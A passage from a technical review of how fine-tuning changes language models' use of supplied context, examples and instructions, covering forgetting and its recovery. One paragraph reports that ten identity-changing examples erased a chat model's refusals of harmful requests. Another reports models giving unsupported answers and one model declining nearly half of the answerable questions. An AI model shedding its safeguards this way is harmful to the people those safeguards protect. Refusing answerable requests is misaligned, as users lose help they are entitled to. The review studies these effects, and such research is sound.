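| DROP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.2 | 45.8 | – |

In the larger model, steering recovered a little under half as much as removing the template did. The researchers chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ for each model on the hidden-sentence test itself, which inflates the gains on that test. The effects on QuAC were tiny, and DROP scores fell slightly. Attention therefore probably accounts for part of the template's effect, but the experiment does not show that it accounts for most of it. Steering is also awkward to use because it is incompatible with several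 common methods for computing attention efficiently.

Their proposed remedy acts during training instead. Wang, Bai and colleagues first score each answer in an instruction dataset by how much a small tuned model attends to the user's text as it processes that answer:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\,\max_h \sum_{x \in X} a_h(y, x),$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $X$ is everything the user has written so far and $a_h$ is the attention of head $h$. A score above 0.6 marks the answer as dependent on the user's text. By this standard, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT qualified, 18% in UltraChat-200k and 23% in WizardLM-70K. During training, the developer adds a special indicator token to those instructions. Afterwards, the user can add the same token to any request that depends on a supplied text.

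The researchers trained three base models on each of the three datasets, with and without the indicator. With it, SQuAD scores rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. Hidden-sentence recall rose in six, was already perfect in two and fell slightly in one. The biggest change was in Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, where recall rose from 34% to 70%. Training the same base model on UltraChat without the indicator gave a recall of 98.5%, so the choice of dataset can matter more than the indicator.

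GPT-4 graded general answer quality on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, on a ten-point scale. Scores rose in six comparisons and fell in three. The largest drop, from 6.5 to 5.7, was in the Llama-2-7B model whose recall had doubled. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that the indicator may become associated with other features of the marked examples, such as their style, especially if there are few examples. Using the indicator also requires someone to decide in advance which requests depend on the text.

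Wang and colleagues reach a conclusion about the cause similar to that of Goyal and colleagues. They trace the template's effect to training examples whose answers barely use what the user wrote. Their evidence is less direct because they show that few examples depend on the user's text and that marking those examples helps, but they don't test whether removing the other examples eliminates the effect. Goyal and colleagues ran that kind of experiment, but for conflicts with stored knowledge.

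### Whether rejecting a false sentence is a fault

Calling lower context reliance a loss assumes that the model ought to follow the text. *Rewired or Gated?* challenges this assumption by comparing how base and instruction-tuned models respond to the same falsehood in two forms. The short form is one false sentence, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The long form adds supporting details, such as that Messi was drafted into the NBA. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

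| Model | Short, base | Short, tuned | Long, base | Long, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject an assertion given without evidence, but had little effect when the same assertion came with apparent evidence. This scepticism may be good calibration, but it offers limited protection because anyone who can write a convincing paragraph can get past it. It can also make a model reject a brief but legitimate update.

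The researchers used no chat template and gave the base and tuned versions of each model exactly the same tokens, so this drop can't be another case of the template suppressing the user's text. The template explains much of the result with hidden sentences, but the drop with conflicts must have another cause.

To find out what tuning had changed, the researchers scored each attention head by how strongly a small change in its output would shift the model's preference between the false answer and the stored one. In each family, at least eight of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same before and after tuning. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the context with their average values, the base models followed the short falsehood 31 to 83 points less often. Doing the same to five randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed the rate by an average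 of at most three points.

The same heads also mattered in the tuned models, although the effects were smaller because those models already seldom followed the short falsehood. Tuning mostly changed how much influence existing components have and did not replace them, which the researchers call gating as opposed to rewiring. This fits suppression of the behaviour better than loss, as does the fact that a longer passage restores it with no change to the weights.

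The two forms of prompt differ in more than their credibility. The short prompt states, for example, that the official language of Afghanistan is French, then begins the same sentence again for the model to finish. The long prompt repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question. A base model continues text, and in ordinary writing a repeated sentence usually ends the same way, so the base model's high score on the short prompt may reflect repetition more than reliance on the supplied claim. The experiment doesn't show which of the differences between the prompts made the tuned models more likely to give the false answer. It also used only models with three or four billion weights, and most of the questions were about which sport an athlete plays.

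Good calibration is at best a partial explanation for what Goyal and colleagues saw. Context reliance fell even though their invented world events came in fluent passages, a form that the tuned models in the head study nearly always accepted. It also fell when the prompt included an instruction to use only the supplied text. And a model that answers "fonder" when the user asks for a phrase that ends in "heavy" has failed to follow the request, which makes no claim about the world that could be doubted.

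### Telling the model which source to use

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that studies disagree because they put models in different situations. When the model sees only a document, whether it follows the document depends mainly on the document's quality. When the model has already committed to its own answer, the outcome depends mainly on how well it learned the fact. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction outweighs both factors.

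The account explains a well-known disagreement between two studies. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that models nearly always followed the document. Both showed the model a single false passage. Longpre and colleagues made theirs by swapping names in real passages, which left clues to the original answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written for the purpose.

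To test the account, the researcher gave five chat models false one-sentence claims about facts such as who directed a film. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false claim. The first two columns of results cover about 450 questions, and the last two cover 100.

| Model | Claim alone | After the model gave its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
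|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The first column is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuned models reject short, unsupported falsehoods. All five models are instruction-tuned and the claims were single sentences with no evidence, yet four of the models followed the claims at least 96% of the time. The obscurity of the facts does not explain this, because the same four followed at least 94% of the claims about the best-known third of the subjects. The models are much larger than those in *Rewired or Gated?*, but a difference in the prompts may matter more. Here a user supplies a statement and then asks a question, which suggests that the statement is there to be used. The small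 models may reject unsupported falsehoods only in text that they are continuing.

How well a model knows a fact mattered more once it had stated its own answer. Llama 4 Maverick then gave way on 85% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 54% of those about the most-viewed. Merely telling a model what it had said before was less effective. GPT-5.5 followed the false claim 98% of the time after a reminder of its answer, but 84% when the answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. (DeepSeek V3's low figure in that column partly reflects hedging, since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.)

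The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. The wording that favoured stored knowledge also gave the models a reason to doubt the document, by warning that it might contain errors. Still, with the same documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from following every false claim to following 8% of them. How often such a model follows a false document is therefore weak evidence of what it is able to do.

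In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, instructing Llama-2-7B to rely on the text did not stop the decline. The newer models are larger and have had far more training, and the comparison doesn't include their base versions, so it can't show which of these differences made them easier to direct. All of the newer models used the document when told to, but Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it more than half the time when told not to.

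## Training models to answer from supplied documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those documents, so a developer can update the information it uses without retraining the model.

Many developers fine-tune models to answer from supplied documents more reliably. This training can greatly help models use the supplied text, but it can weaken their recall or their ability to follow other kinds of instructions.

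### Tuning with and without documents

Lee and colleagues, whose study was discussed earlier, made the most direct comparison of instruction tuning with and without context. They tuned two copies each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. For only one copy of each model, the training data also included relevant passages, each placed just before the sentences it supported. The loss covered only the response for both copies.

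The copies tuned with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across eleven tests that supply a text with each question. The gain was about 15 points on NQ Conflict, where the text contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and 4.5 points on the other ten tests. Scores fell in 5 of the 33 comparisons. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, tuned with LoRA, gained 18 to 19 points on NQ Conflict.

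When the researchers took the passages away, the copies tuned with them answered fewer questions correctly than the copies tuned without them. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, attributes this to gradual forgetting of what the model knew. One experiment in the published version suggests instead that the copies tuned with passages memorized less from the training data. The researchers changed the training passages and answers to contradict the models' existing knowledge. The model trained with passages memorized fewer of the false answers and kept more of its old knowledge than the model trained without them, presumably because it could take each false answer from the passage and so needed to memorize less.

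These models may therefore have weaker recall because they learned fewer new facts, rather than because they forgot more old ones. The main comparison can't show which happened, because it is between two tuned copies and doesn't include the base model.

Adding documents to the training data helped Llama-3.1-8B only when the loss covered just the response. Its average score was then 61.5, compared with 57.7 with no passages and 55.9 when it was also trained to predict the words of the passages. On NQ Conflict, the corresponding scores were 72.3, 60.7 and 47.0. The loss on the response rewards the model for using the passage it was given, whereas the model can lower its loss on the passage itself by memorizing it.

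The models' tendency to use supplied material carried over to images. After the researchers gave each copy the same further training to handle pictures, the copies first tuned with passages scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher on AMBER, which tests whether a model describes things that aren't in the picture.

A developer who needs a model both to recall facts and to read supplied documents can mix the two kinds of training data. An even mixture gave the best balance, but using two separate models, chosen by whether the prompt contained a document, scored slightly higher (56.7 against 55.6, averaged over nine tests with and without texts). The two models can be small LoRA adapters on one base model, which gave a similar advantage.

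This approach assumes that the documents are relevant and correct. The advantage of tuning with passages shrank as the number of retrieved documents rose towards 20, and Lee and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents misled the model. They also warn that a model trained to rely on its documents may repeat false or harmful content from them. Both copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same on seven general tests (68.4 and 68.2), but these are mostly multiple-choice and don't measure whether the model still follows written instructions.

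### Correcting a wrong answer

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* tests a more ordinary conflict, in which the model is wrong and the document is right. The researchers collected questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered wrongly from memory, then asked them again with a real document containing the correct answer. The model repeated its wrong answer in only 1.6% of cases on average, and in 1.2% after fine-tuning on each dataset's training questions.

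That improvement is small because there was little room for it, and on TriviaQA the figure rose from 3.4% to 4.4%. The share of correct answers improved more, from 77% to 86% on average. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The researchers checked 100 wrong answers from another model, Mixtral-8x7B, by hand and found that 42 had the wrong format, which training on the same dataset would readily correct.

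The model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the document. One question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's answer from memory was Beyoncé, but the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test this effect, the researchers added the model's wrong answer to the prompt under the words "Unrelated text". This made the original model keep its wrong answer 7.9 percentage points more often, and the fine-tuned model 4.3 points more often. TriviaQA was again the exception. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

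Training can help more when the documents contain invented facts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several methods on multi-step questions, each with a document that contains several false facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the one the document supports.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with an ordinary prompt | 22.5 | 50.2 |
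| Prompt designed to favour the document | 57.3 | 61.1 |
| Context-DPO (preference training) | 67.7 | 50.1 |
| CANOE (preference training) | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 87.7 | 89.7 |

The paper's method, ProbeRAG, splits the document into single statements and drops the irrelevant ones. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state to detect which statements contradict the model's stored knowledge, and ProbeRAG puts markers around them. Fine-tuning uses the usual loss plus a term that rewards attention to the marked statements.

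Llama already had much of the ability before any such training, since a better prompt alone raised its score by 35 points. Context-DPO helped Llama a great deal and Qwen not at all, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

### The cost to instruction following

Kortukov and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a chat model to answer questions about documents could make it less general. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of generality in *Dancing in Chains*. They trained Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on user conversations, to answer questions from retrieved passages and to summarize news articles.

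Faithfulness measures how well the text supports the answer. An extracted answer counted as faithful if it appeared word for word in the passages. For full-sentence answers and summaries, a separate model estimated whether the text implied the answer. GPT-4 rated the responses to open-ended instructions that came with no document. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Training after Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, sentences and summaries | Faithfulness, extracted answers | Instruction following |
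|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Document tasks and instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Both, then 8,000 selected answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Both, then 2,000 selected answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training on document tasks alone nearly doubled faithfulness on sentences and summaries but lowered the instruction-following score by 37.9%. The gain for extracted answers is probably exaggerated, because a correct answer in Vicuna's own words scores zero unless the same string appears in the passages. Part of the gain therefore comes from learning to reply with a bare phrase.

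GPT-4 may have given lower scores for instruction following simply because the responses were shorter. Answers in the document datasets averaged between 6 and 76 tokens, depending on the dataset, compared with 305 in the instruction data. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at prompts where the response length had changed by no more than 10 tokens. The score fell by 22.0% on these prompts, compared with 36.8% on an unfiltered sample.

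So brevity isn't the whole explanation, but the control doesn't show how much of the fall brevity accounts for. The filter tends to keep prompts that Vicuna already answered briefly, which may be easier or suffer less for other reasons. Elsewhere, the paper describes the filter as keeping responses "maximally 10 tokens longer", which would let much shorter ones through. The control also doesn't show what was wrong with the responses of normal length. Shi and colleagues' models, trained on short facts, likewise made more errors even when their responses were about as long as before.

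Wu and colleagues then reversed the order, training LLaMA-7B on document tasks first and on general instructions second. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while faithfulness on sentences and summaries fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Part of this fall came from longer answers, which leave more room for unsupported statements, but faithfulness also dropped substantially among answers no longer than the reference. Faithfulness on extracted answers fell much less. Every document prompt told the model not to add information from outside the text, so better general instruction following should have made the model more faithful.

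The paper presents these results as a trade-off between two objectives, but the third row of the table suggests that most of the conflict comes from the datasets. When Wu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, the model kept nearly all of its gain in faithfulness and lost only 0.04 on instruction following. They had also removed every example with a supplied text from the instruction data, so the second stage of the reverse experiment gave the model no practice in using documents.

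The proposed remedy, RESET, starts from the model trained on the mixture. The model writes several answers to each training prompt under different sampling settings, automatic judges score them, and the model trains briefly on the best one. A more selective version, with 2,000 answers instead of 8,000, did best overall. The same faithfulness scores are used to select the answers and later to evaluate the model, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that the judges score highly. However, scores also rose on datasets that the selected answers didn't come from. On WikiSum, a summarization test, faithfulness rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

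Fine-tuning can be narrow even when it consists entirely of training a model to search its prompt. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes small models trained only to output the four-digit code of the right document. One of them, Qwen3-0.6B, lost 6.6 points on MMLU and 9.0 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation. The paper attributes the loss to the lack of general data in the training mixture rather than to any incompatibility between searching and writing.

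### Choosing the examples in the prompt

Supplied text can also include solved examples, and a developer may want a model that keeps improving as users add corrections to a stored collection of them. In-context fine-tuning trains for this with prompts that each contain a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and it computes the loss only on the answer to the new problem. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on how the developer chooses the examples.

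Their main experiment fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion weights to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. Each language had a general test set and a specialized one, such as medical or legal text, giving 32 combinations of model, language and test set. Every training run used 50,000 sentence pairs, with up to five example translations in each prompt. The researchers then tested the models with examples that ranged from unrelated to nearly identical to the sentence being translated.

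Models trained with randomly chosen examples learned to ignore them. In nearly all 32 configurations, their accuracy was almost flat across the range. When a closely related example was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples in the prompt, which did worse than the untuned models. This is probably because a random sentence pair rarely helps with the next translation, so training does little to reward using it.

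The opposite choice is to retrieve the most similar examples for each training sentence. Models trained this way made good use of related examples but were usually the weakest when nothing similar was available. They also sometimes copied an example's translation. When asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, one model returned the translation of an example about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, although the two sentences had little in common besides the word "Iraq".

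Malu and colleagues tracked the use and copying of examples during training. To measure use, they placed a paraphrase of the test sentence, paired with its correct translation, among random examples and checked how closely the output followed that pair. This score fell steadily under training with random examples. To measure copying, they shuffled the translations so that none matched its sentence, then checked whether the output matched a translation that wasn't attached to the paraphrase. Training with similar examples produced more copying. Real prompts don't look like the shuffled ones, so this score can't estimate how often copying would happen in use.

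A third score, meant to measure what the model had learned in its weights, is harder to interpret. It compares the model's output when given random examples with its output when given none, so a model that ignores its examples would score well even if it translated badly.

Their remedy mixes the two kinds of training prompt. Half contain random examples, a quarter contain the most similar ones, and a quarter contain one similar example among random ones. In about a tenth of the all-random and all-similar prompts, a paraphrase of the target sentence with the correct answer replaces one example. Models trained on this mixture were among the best when given closely related examples and remained competitive when given unrelated ones. Results were similar for turning questions into database queries and for converting requests in three languages into a formal notation.

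The paraphrases seem to matter more than the exact recipe. Without them, accuracy fell when a test prompt contained a near-duplicate, and without the retrieved examples it fell at moderate similarity. But a plain mixture of random and similar prompts did as well as the full recipe without paraphrases, so combining similar and random examples within one prompt had no visible benefit on these tasks. When the pool held a paraphrase of every training sentence and the closest examples were always retrieved, accuracy fell sharply on test prompts that contained nothing similar, because the model always had the answer in its prompt during training and didn't need to learn to translate.

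These results help explain why solved examples in the training input protected some models and not others. Goyal and colleagues' results with context-critical examples also suggest that a model learns to use a text when the text helps it predict the answer. Malu and colleagues add that the model needs practice with texts that don't help, or it may use texts indiscriminately.

### When the document lacks the answer

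A reliable model should also decline to answer when its documents don't contain the information needed. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking each question twice, once with a text sufficient to answer it and once with the key information altered or removed. For example, one version might name the engineer who designed a bridge, while the other mentions only "an engineer".

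Most of the 39 tested models answered too readily. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 49% of the questions whose text was insufficient and declined 9% of those whose text was sufficient. Reasoning made this worse in some recent models. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the insufficient cases without a reasoning trace and 57% with one. A few models declined too often instead. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct declined 48% of the questions it had enough information to answer. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, so the models must have used stored knowledge or guessed correctly, despite the requirement to use only the text.

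Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on different mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. A higher share of answerable questions improved the models' answers but led to more unsupported answers, while a higher share of unanswerable questions made the models decline too often. When the two kinds of questions came from different datasets, models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking whether the text contained the answer.

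The training data thus determine which uses of context improve and which weaken. If the documents always contain the answer, a model learns to find it but gets no practice in recognizing when it is missing. To teach both skills, a developer can pair the same question with two nearly identical texts, only one of which contains the answer, so that the correct response depends only on whether the relevant information is present.

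## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main cases in which further training weakened another ability. "Not tested" means the researchers did not try to restore the ability in the damaged model, although several found ways to prevent the damage.

| Study and model | Further training | Measure | Change | Did the ability come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: mT5 XXL (13 billion weights) | True-or-false labels | TriviaQA with one example | 17.58 to 0.15 | Not tested |
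| *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Humanities questions without examples | Gain from seven examples | +6.5 to −3.2 points | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues: three models (3 to 4 billion) | Short factual answers | IFEval | −44.9 points on average | Not tested |
| Fu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | Worked mathematics solutions | MathIF hard accuracy | 16.0% to 7.9% | Not tested |
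| Sheikh: Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Repeated mathematics solutions, then everyday instructions | Mathematics problems solved | 95.4% to 59.3% | Yes, after 20 steps on general chat |
| Dierking and colleagues: Llama-3.1 | One side of value questions | Multiple-choice steerability | 88% to 0.9% | Yes, to 95%, after training on recognition questions |
| Goyal and colleagues: Llama-2-7B | Broad instructions | Context reliance | 30% to 60%, then 35% | A prompt to prefer the text did not stop the fall |
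| Wang, Bai and colleagues: eight chat models (7 to 27 billion) | Broad instructions | Recall of a hidden sentence | 100% to 84.7% in the worst case | Yes, to 99.3%, without the chat template |
| Wu and colleagues: Vicuna-7B | Document tasks | GPT-4's rating of instruction following | 0.79 to 0.49 | Not tested |

### Why the drops cannot be ranked

mT5's fall on TriviaQA looks modest at 17 points, but it wiped out 99% of the score. The 45-point fall on IFEval is far larger on paper, yet those models could still satisfy some of the prompts.

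Scoring rules also change the size of a drop. If Dierking and colleagues had scored the requests for each side separately instead of jointly, the same answers would have shown a drop from roughly 94% to 50%, about half as large.

The IFEval figure is an average across six fine-tuned models, while the hidden-sentence figure is the worst result among eight. Sheikh's 59.3% comes from a stress test at three times the usual learning rate, and Joshi and colleagues' experiments suggest that gentler training would have shrunk several of the other drops.

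### Recovery by prompt and by training

People who use a model through a company's service can usually change the prompt but not the weights, so an ability that returns only after retraining is effectively lost to them.

Changing the prompt helped most clearly in the hidden-sentence tests, where removing the chat template raised recall in all eight chat models. Repeating the requirements just before the answer also helped Qwen3-32B on MathIF, although it's unclear from the experiment how much of the original shortfall came from reasoning training. Llama-3.1 could still argue for the side it was trained against when the prompt offered no options to choose from.

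Other prompt changes worked only partly or not at all. Different opening words restored summarizing but not question writing in one of Yang and colleagues' classification-trained models. Adding "Wait" to the drilled mathematics model's reasoning recovered less than half of its extra loss, and telling Llama-2-7B to use the supplied text did not stop its reliance on context from falling.

Further training restored nearly all of the lost mathematical ability and steerability, but only the mathematical ability recovered through training that did not resemble the test. In HypeNet-5B, researchers recovered only part of the lost retrieval ability by restoring the old query and key weights. This method required access to the weights but no training.

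When researchers have tried to restore an ability that the original model had firmly, they have usually succeeded at least in part, so the evidence in those cases favors suppression over loss. That conclusion doesn't extend to the whole table, because five of the nine rows include no attempt at recovery, and the small linear attention network shows that training can remove a mechanism completely. For someone who can only change the prompt, the evidence is considerably less encouraging than the word "suppressed" suggests.

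### Spurious forgetting

Research on factual knowledge has tested the difference more directly. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that is not caused by a loss of knowledge.

In one experiment, researchers invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, taught it to answer questions about the same people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

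To find out whether the damaged model still stored the facts, the researchers retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the model at the end of the stage. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, so it could only have restored the model's way of answering such questions.

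Zheng and colleagues write performance as the sum of "task alignment" (the ability to apply knowledge to a task) and underlying knowledge. A product would describe their result better, because a model with all the knowledge and no task alignment scores close to zero.

The safety experiment is less decisive. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusal is a simple behaviour, and the ten refusals demonstrated exactly what the test measured. Without a comparison model that had never learned to refuse, the experiment doesn't show how much of the old safety training survived.

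Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed that a model can recover some forgotten facts without retraining on them. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. No fact from A reappeared in training, so the recovered facts must have remained in the model when recall collapsed. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined steadily.

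A two-layer network reproduces this sequence. It stores each fact under a key, a list of numbers that stands for the fact's subject:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is a part common to all keys, $e_i$ is particular to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Early in fine-tuning, the internal state for an old fact, $h_a$, changes at approximately the rate

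$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The rate is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together toward the new answers. Their positions relative to one another hardly change, which is why the facts survive.

The network then rescales each state to a fixed length, as real language models do. If the common shift is three times as large as the part that identifies a fact, and at right angles to it, rescaling leaves the identifying part at about a third of its former size. The shift at first helps with the new facts, but it becomes a hindrance once the network has learned them individually, and training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the later, lasting decline.

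The researchers tested this explanation with two interventions. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a transformer trained on the biographies, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. Forgetting can therefore involve both suppression and loss, which a single test score can't distinguish.

These experiments tested recall of facts, not use of information in the prompt. The parallel with mT5 is still suggestive, because "True" and "False" make up an even smaller part of the vocabulary than the new answers in these experiments. If fine-tuning pushes the model toward those two words on every prompt, it could hide other abilities in much the same way, but this is still a hypothesis.

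*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) places the disruption in the first few tokens of the answer. That fits the hidden-sentence tests, where supplying the opening words of the answer helped the worst-affected model. It fits the drilled mathematics model less well, because that model often stopped early even when the prompt had already started its reasoning trace.

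### What predicts the damage

When a model is fine-tuned on answers in a uniform format, its performance tends to collapse quickly on tasks that need another format, especially if one format covers the entire dataset. Keeping answers at their original length is not enough to prevent damage. When Shi and colleagues replayed the instruction dataset's own answers, responses to mathematics problems kept their original length, but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points. It fell by 0.2 points when they replayed the original model's answers.

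For context reliance and steerability, the better predictor is whether the right answer in training depends on the text or viewpoint in the prompt. If it doesn't, the model can lower its loss without using the part of the prompt that matters later. Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiments are the best evidence for this.

Damage also tends to be worst where a new prompt looks like the training prompts but needs a different answer. PaLM 8B, trained to translate into French, lost far more on German and Romanian translation than on trivia. Llama-3.1 lost steerability sooner in the two-option format used in its training than in prose. This pattern would explain why an unfamiliar prompt sometimes restores an ability. But damage can also occur without this resemblance, since mT5 collapsed on tasks as different as trivia and summarization.

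The number of training steps alone is a poor predictor of the damage. Much of it came early in the mT5 and invented-biography cases and for multiple-choice steerability, but free-form steerability lasted much longer, and Llama-2-7B's context reliance improved before it declined. Stopping training early may therefore preserve only some abilities.

### Training on the model's own answers

Several researchers have argued that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or calls to software tools, and tested them on six older benchmarks, including IFEval. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics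 runs.

The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model can't explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written itself. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already has some chance of giving, whereas a supervised dataset can train it toward any text.

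In their experiments, forgetting rose with the distance between the trained model and the original, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $\tau$ is the set of new prompts. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

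The classifier helps to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how far the network moves from its original behaviour. It had to recognise handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The researchers could therefore work out which set of correct labels was closest to what the network already produced. The network forgot less after supervised training on those labels than after reinforcement learning, so in this case staying close to the original behaviour mattered more than the training method.

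How far a model moves from the original does not always predict how much ability it loses. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the model it was compared with, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. In Sheikh's experiments, one model moved three quarters as far as the drilled one and suffered almost no damage.

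How far the weights move looks like an even less reliable sign of forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised training changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning in every layer. But Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of weight change during supervised training and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot badly and those that did not.

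In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights, and again found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had written in advance still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting.

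Their explanation treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. Keeping probability on the old behaviour does not reduce the loss in supervised training on new data, so training moves that probability to the new behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a simple mixture of this kind, the best solution gives the old behaviour no weight unless training includes replay. The argument assumes that the model can hold the two behaviours separately. When Chen and colleagues simulated a single behaviour that had to move, the reinforcement-style objective caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised one.

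Joshi and colleagues replied in November 2026 that much of the reported gap comes from the settings used for supervised training. They revisited Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU, the case where supervised training had caused the most forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and found settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, which fell short on the new task, but they compared only two rates.

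Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations. The model generates an answer, and a slowly updated copy with the demonstration in its prompt supplies the target probabilities. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, using the settings that gave each method the best total score on the new skill and old abilities.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old abilities | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old abilities |
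|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are close on chemistry and software tools, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. It also works across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems more forgiving, though it isn't the only way to avoid forgetting.

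How well the demonstrations fit the model also affects how much it forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test outside the training data, the trained Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

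These comparisons are only indirect evidence about the use of context. They measured instruction following with IFEval, but not learning from examples, reliance on a contradictory document or steerability. Reinforcement learning does not protect an ability when the reward is one-sided. Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs also reduced steerability, but the model did not write its own answers in those runs, so they do not directly test on-policy training.

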